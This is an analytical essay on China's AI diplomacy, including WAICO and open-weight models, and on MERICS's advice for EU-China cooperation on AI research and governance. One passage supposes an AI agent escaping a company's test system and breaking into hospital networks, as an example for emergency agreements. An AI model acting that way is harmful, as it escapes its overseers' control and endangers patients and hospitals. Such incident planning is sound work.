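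Chinese AI products are attractive because of their low prices and their fit with local needs. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes services in local languages and "AI-in-a-box" systems for places with little computing power. Many Chinese companies also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. ChinaTechNews's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) cites three billion downloads in six months for Alibaba's Qwen models, far more than for Google's or Meta's open models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) gives a total of nearly one billion. Either number would indicate wide use, but download counts include repeated and automated downloads, and neither total shows how many users are in poorer countries.

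The US has done more since MERICS complained that democracies were standing by. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and in June 2026 it signed a joint statement on AI opportunities with 34 other countries. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among policy experts in July, several of whom asked what Pax Silica had to offer. Members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models after the US government held up the release of one. MERICS was largely right on this point, because China is offering something that many governments want and the American alternative is still limited.

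### Does accepting it make them dependent?

DFRLab thinks a country that adopts one layer of Chinese technology has a reason to adopt the next, because the parts work together and replacing them is expensive. Chinese policy banks and business associations help to arrange the deals, which makes them easier to accept. Huawei's position in telecommunications grew this way, and the same probably applies to data centres and cloud services, which are costly to build. A ministry that has moved its records and trained its staff on one system will be reluctant to change suppliers.

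Models are different, because a ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers pays Alibaba nothing and can replace it with another model fairly cheaply. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments collected by the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argued that nobody can charge much for a model that anyone can use. She said Chinese companies can therefore lead in capability and still earn almost nothing from their models. Her argument undermines MERICS's claim about "market dominance," at least if dominance is supposed to be profitable.

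Open weights do not remove dependence entirely. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, launched just before the Shanghai conference in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Few poor countries have the hardware to run a model that large, so most users there would have to rent it from a cloud provider, Chinese or not. They also depend on the developer for the next version. According to Chatham House, Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. A restriction could push committed users towards services hosted in China, but it would drive others away.

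China is not the dominant supplier of computing power either. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Many governments use both countries' technology. Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and also joined Pax Silica in June 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, the US State Department drafted a letter against this kind of overlap but had not sent it by mid-August. The draft warns partners against "duplicative initiatives" without naming China or WAICO.

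The comparison with telecommunications fits AI infrastructure well but AI models poorly. MERICS uses the phrase "the Chinese AI stack" for both, which makes their dangers look more alike than they are.

### Does dependence give China influence over norms?

This is the weakest part of the argument, although it could happen in several ways. One is through the models themselves. Wang points out that Chinese models come with the Party's information controls built in, so every country that adopts them may also adopt Beijing's version of sensitive subjects. Basu gives the example of a model that suppresses material about the right to protest wherever someone uses it. Developers can retrain an open model to remove these controls, but many won't. Even then, the models would spread censorship without necessarily convincing governments that it is right.

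Technical standards could have a more direct effect. The Action Plan proposes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". If a country accepted a Chinese safety test in place of its own, it would also accept Chinese criteria for safety, which in China include political ones. China would have to accept foreign tests in return, and it has not published terms for this. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will allow real variety or lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice.

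WAICO could also help China diplomatically. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another of CEIAS's contributors, argued that it need not replace existing forums to do so, because it can make China's approach seem normal to its members, who may then promote it in more important forums. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, expected WAICO to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. She thought norms might spread through infrastructure and models rather than documents, which is close to Arcesati's view. But she also said WAICO mostly brings together projects that China already runs with individual countries.

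The telecommunications precedent gives less support here than Arcesati suggested. Basu agrees with her that exports and UN diplomacy are "two sides of the same coin", but his review of a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy finds that developing countries bought the equipment without adopting the whole outlook. More of them, including democracies such as India and Indonesia, now block websites and shut down the internet, but he attributes this mainly to their own politics. If he is right, Huawei's success took sales from Western companies and may have given Beijing leverage, but did much less to change what other governments believe.

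Basu also wrote, in May 2026, that developing countries had not backed China's proposed new institutions. That was out of date within two months, as developing countries joined WAICO. Still, WAICO's membership is weak evidence that Chinese technology changes minds. Belarus, Cuba and Myanmar already supported state control of information, without persuasion from Huawei. The membership of Brazil, Kenya and South Africa is more informative, but joining commits them to little so far, and a government may simply want the training. The 2024 resolutions don't show whether countries changed their views, because the Assembly adopted both by consensus. A divided vote on surveillance or human rights would be much better evidence if these countries abandoned earlier positions to side with China.

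Some observers doubt that WAICO has much pull. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models. They also said, wrongly, that it had few African participants; ten of the 29 founders are African. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Pakistan, which is a founding member, was more welcoming in Asia Times (2026). He thought the offer met a real need and that countries used to taking rules from others should engage with it, but that China still had to deliver on it.

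The most concrete promise is 5,000 training and research places for developing countries over five years. Even if all went to WAICO's members, each country other than China would get fewer than 30 a year, too few to build an AI industry. The places could matter more if they go to officials, because in a small country 30 people may be most of those who will ever work on AI rules.

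## How did MERICS advise Europe to respond?

MERICS analysts advised Europe to keep working with China on AI, but to choose its partners and subjects more carefully. In November 2023, Rebecca Arcesati and three colleagues applied this advice to scientific research. In December 2025, Arcesati extended it to frontier AI, where she thought experts could make more progress than governments.

### 36,951 joint papers

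In *AI Entanglements*, Arcesati, Chang and colleagues (2023) searched OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, to measure how closely European and Chinese researchers work together. They found 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with at least one author at a Chinese institution and one at an institution in the EU, Britain, Norway or Switzerland. They also analysed investment deals, studied several laboratories and interviewed eight people. The German Foreign Office supported the work.

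British institutions contributed to about 47 percent of the joint papers, and German ones to about 12 percent. Almost half of the papers therefore involve a country outside the EU, where Brussels cannot set the rules. By 2021, 21 percent of Britain's AI papers had a Chinese co-author, while only about 3 percent of China's English-language AI papers had a British one. MERICS thought this might mean Britain was becoming dependent on Chinese talent.

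The count relies on keywords, so it may miss new fields. It also assigns researchers to countries by institution, and many of the "European" authors were probably Chinese students and postdoctoral researchers. It leaves out Chinese-language journals, which published about 80 percent of China's papers in 2020, so Europe's share of Chinese research is smaller than it looks.

Of the joint papers, 16,386 had co-authors at Chinese institutions controlled by the military or closely tied to it. The authors call this roughly half, though it is 44 percent. Many of these co-authors worked at the "Seven Sons of National Defense", nominally civilian universities that supply research and staff to China's arms industry. The percentage is based on the co-authors' institutions, not the subject of the research, and some of the papers were about medicine or the environment.

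Arcesati and her colleagues therefore also searched for military and surveillance uses. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich co-authored a paper with colleagues at a Chinese military university on extracting data from remote sensing images, a step that automated targeting requires. A year earlier, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield and co-authors at a Chinese university proposed a better way to detect "abnormalities" in people's behaviour on surveillance video. The co-authors' university runs joint laboratories with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

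Despite these cases, Arcesati and colleagues advised Europe to recalibrate its ties with China rather than cut them. They argued that most European research would be published anyway, and that the same computer vision techniques can find cancer cells or pick out the faces of an ethnic group. Europe also had more to learn as China improved. Joint papers received more citations than purely European ones, which Arcesati and colleagues took as a sign that Chinese co-authors increase the impact of European work. The difference may be partly because stronger researchers find it easier to attract foreign partners.

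MERICS wanted governments to stop the most dangerous projects and help researchers judge the rest. Its options included a body to advise on Chinese partners, narrowly targeted screening of staff, and possibly export controls on some specialised AI software. Advice can work, as it did with a mathematician who develops algorithms for recognising targets. He or she was about to invite a Chinese researcher who works on killer drones, but dropped the plan after hearing from security advisers. But an export control officer said that scientists at the officer's own university routinely did "clearly dual-use" work, with both civilian and military uses, with Chinese partners linked to the military or security services. Voluntary advice would probably not be enough at a university like that.

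### Experts before governments

Arcesati took a similar approach in her chapter for di Carlo on governing frontier AI. She thought a major agreement between the EU and China was unattainable because no government wants to hold back its own AI without assurance that its rivals will do the same. Chinese hackers also attack European targets, so she expected talks about AI and cybercrime to consist mostly of each side stating its concerns. She was more hopeful about keeping knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors, because even rival governments want that.

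Arcesati recommended starting with talks between scientists and policy advisers. European and Chinese experts already meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and in a dialogue between Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. She credited British institutions with leading much of this work and thought the EU should support more of it. The Communist Party's concerns about AI were also widening, which gave the two sides more to discuss.

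Arcesati acknowledged that such exchanges rarely change policy, because governments hesitate to act on what scientists tell them. Her first recommendation was therefore that European leaders openly support the exchanges. She wrote that people in Europe often treat engagement with China on AI as taboo, and the European Commission has stressed cooperation with democracies instead. Political support could make it easier for European researchers to take part, but it would help Chinese participants less because their government strictly controls scientific exchanges with foreigners.

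### Different laws, and too little knowledge of China

The EU has one broad AI law, while China has separate rules for particular uses and relies heavily on technical standards, some of which may later become binding. EU regulators also focus more on personal data and individual rights, while the Chinese government has long prioritized controlling information. Arcesati saw these differences as an obstacle to common rules, but thought regulators could still exchange views on specific problems.

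She was more critical of how little European institutions know about China. In her view, misconceptions about Chinese surveillance contributed to the EU's ban on using AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. She agreed with rejecting practices that endanger human rights, but thought ignorance had turned that rejection into a barrier to almost any contact with China on AI. Second, she recommended that EU and national regulators build expertise on China, study its most advanced models and talk to companies such as DeepSeek.

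One of her examples is R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in early 2025. Testers found that it handled sensitive data insecurely and that attackers could easily manipulate it. Arcesati argued that R1 also exposed a weakness in the EU AI Act, because its "size" was below the Act's threshold for "systemic risk". Developers of models above the threshold have extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents.

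R1 was indeed below the threshold, but the threshold does not measure size. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters the model uses at a time and by the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. The company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

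6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, and turning V3 into R1 took comparatively little extra computing.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. This is presumably the "flexibility" Arcesati mentions. The Act's rules for general-purpose models also did not begin to apply until August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. R1 is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in the law than she suggests. But it supports her recommendation on expertise, because the Commission can use its discretion well only if its staff understand Chinese models.

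### The risk of leaks

Arcesati conceded that technical cooperation could help China's military. If European and Chinese experts jointly tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they would need to know which answers were useful, and that knowledge is itself dangerous. Joint tests could also reveal weaknesses in a rival's systems. She expected the European AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, and France's national AI evaluation institute to be reluctant to share such expertise.

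The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is part of China's main body for international talks on AI safety, but it is on the US trade blacklist, which may discourage European partners from working with it. The EU's AI Office also had less money and staff for this kind of work than Britain's AI Security Institute.

Arcesati's answer, and her third recommendation, was to choose narrow subjects with relatively low risks. Drawing on earlier proposals for American and British talks with China, she suggested five:

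- agreements on preparing for emergencies;
- funding for research on safety and verification;
- frameworks for testing and evaluating models;
- measures against proliferation;
- details about risks and good ways to assess them.

The third of these presumably refers to a framework for testing rather than the tests themselves, since testing is also her example of how secrets could leak. Experts can discuss when developers should test a model and who should check the results without exchanging dangerous test questions.

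She did not describe what an emergency agreement would contain, but it might cover, for example, an AI agent that escapes from a European company's test system and breaks into hospital networks in several countries, including China. European officials could tell Beijing that this was an accident, when it began and which kinds of systems were affected. Both sides could agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, whom to call and how quickly, and could practise with invented incidents. None of this would require sharing the model's weights, its code or details of how to reproduce the failure.

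Technical clues for recognising the agent would be harder to handle. Chinese hospitals would need them to block it, but the clues might also reveal unfixed security flaws. European officials could send enough information to stop the attack and withhold the rest until a repair was ready.

Experts could draft an arrangement like this, but it would also need governments to run it. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, even though both have more AI secrets to protect than the EU does. Arcesati was therefore probably right that the subject is relatively safe.

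### Should democracies agree first?

Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian politician in charge of the AI Act in the European Parliament, proposed a different sequence. He told Euronews in November 2023 that democracies should first align with one another as closely as possible and then have "a proper conversation with China", as Pitchers reported. A common position would make it harder for Beijing to play Western governments off against each other.

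But the United States and the EU have moved further apart since then. Arcesati (2026) wrote that Washington, once a partner in reducing dependence on Chinese technology, was now undermining the EU. Her chapter, *EU*, appeared in *Fragmented Europe*, a report by the European Think Tank Network on China that MERICS published in June 2026. Europe might wait a long time for the democracies to agree. The expert exchanges that Arcesati recommends don't require a common position, because they don't bind any government. Tudorache's argument is stronger against a formal EU-China agreement, which Arcesati did not expect anyway.

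According to MERICS, Arcesati also contributed to ChinaFile's June 2026 discussion of AI governance. The discussion's entry on Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, shows how little influence Europe has over the most advanced AI. Anthropic did not invite even the EU's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos until shortly before the discussion. Europe's alliance with the United States did not guarantee it early access to a model that could affect its security, which makes it more important for European regulators to have their own expertise.

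Tom Abram, of the Foundation for Strategic Research in France, made a broader case for cooperation in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026). He focused on where and how to cooperate, and thought AI governance could become an area of relative agreement, as climate change has traditionally been. He suggested Europe could learn from China's rules on labelling AI-generated content and its registers of algorithms. He also wanted more dialogue on military AI, which is not on Arcesati's list. Abram has taken part in some of these dialogues and came away thinking the two sides could agree on more.

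China's AI registers let regulators see which AI services are in use, and European regulators might want the same information. But China requires registration especially for systems that could shape public opinion or "mobilise society", so the registers are also useful for political control. Abram acknowledged that Europe could not copy them unchanged. He said EU law mainly protects people from abuses by the state, while Chinese law gives the state power to protect the social and political order.

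### Is it unfair to single out Chinese companies?

The Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, also wrote a chapter for di Carlo. The chapter is about TikTok rather than frontier AI, but its argument applies to companies such as DeepSeek. The center objected to judging a platform by its owner's nationality when opaque and biased algorithms are common on large platforms everywhere. It proposed that independent auditors test what an algorithm does without seeing its source code, and that regulators hold all companies to the same standards.

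Equal treatment is a good principle for many risks. An American model that gives criminals dangerous instructions is no safer than a Chinese one that does the same. The AI Act's threshold also applies wherever the developer is based. Arcesati's call for more expertise on China is compatible with this principle, because regulators can study Chinese models closely and still apply the same tests to everyone.

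A supplier's nationality matters more when it keeps access to a product after selling it. In her 2026 chapter, Arcesati discussed Chinese solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the power grid and need remote access for updates. She argued that Chinese suppliers carry extra risk because the Communist Party is above the law and limits companies' independence. An audit of how a system behaves today can't rule out that a government will later order the supplier to change it. This risk also applies to an AI service that a company runs from China, but much less to an open model on a European server. Regulators could assess this risk for suppliers from every country, although doing so would still affect Chinese companies more than most.

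### What Europe has done since

Since 2025, European policy has done more to reduce dependence than to advance dialogue. According to Arcesati, the EU now excludes Chinese organisations from large parts of Horizon Europe, its main research programme. The exclusion is blunter than the case-by-case approach she and her colleagues recommended in 2023. It may also change less than it seems to, because about 80 percent of the joint papers that named a funder had Chinese funding. The Commission has also proposed a law that would let it restrict products when dependence on one or a few suppliers creates a serious security risk.

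Tanner and colleagues describe how the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, in June 2026. Pax Silica's declaration is non-binding and does not prevent members from talking to China. But by joining, the EU worked more closely with Washington on technology while the two disagreed about much else.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies signed it, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. Neither China nor the United States signed, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). This roughly matches Tudorache's approach, in which willing partners agree first, but it lacks the most powerful democracy. If the signatories build a working alert system, they could later offer China a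 limited connection to it.

Contacts with China have been more modest. France sent its special envoy for AI to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, which Arcesati called a positive sign. A year later the EU and China both took part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where a senior Commission official called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. But all 193 UN members were invited, so the meeting was no substitute for direct talks between the EU and China.

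*China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* (Ng, 2026) reports that the EU and China agreed in June 2026 on a new ministerial channel for trade and investment, with four working groups. AI came up separately, at an official round table in Hangzhou that September, according to a report for the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (Wang, 2026). The participants called for more cooperation on AI governance and discussed job losses as well as safety. One Chinese speaker proposed more joint police work against AI-related crime. The organisers were the EU's Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society groups, and its Chinese counterpart. Both can advise governments but cannot commit them to sharing information in an emergency.
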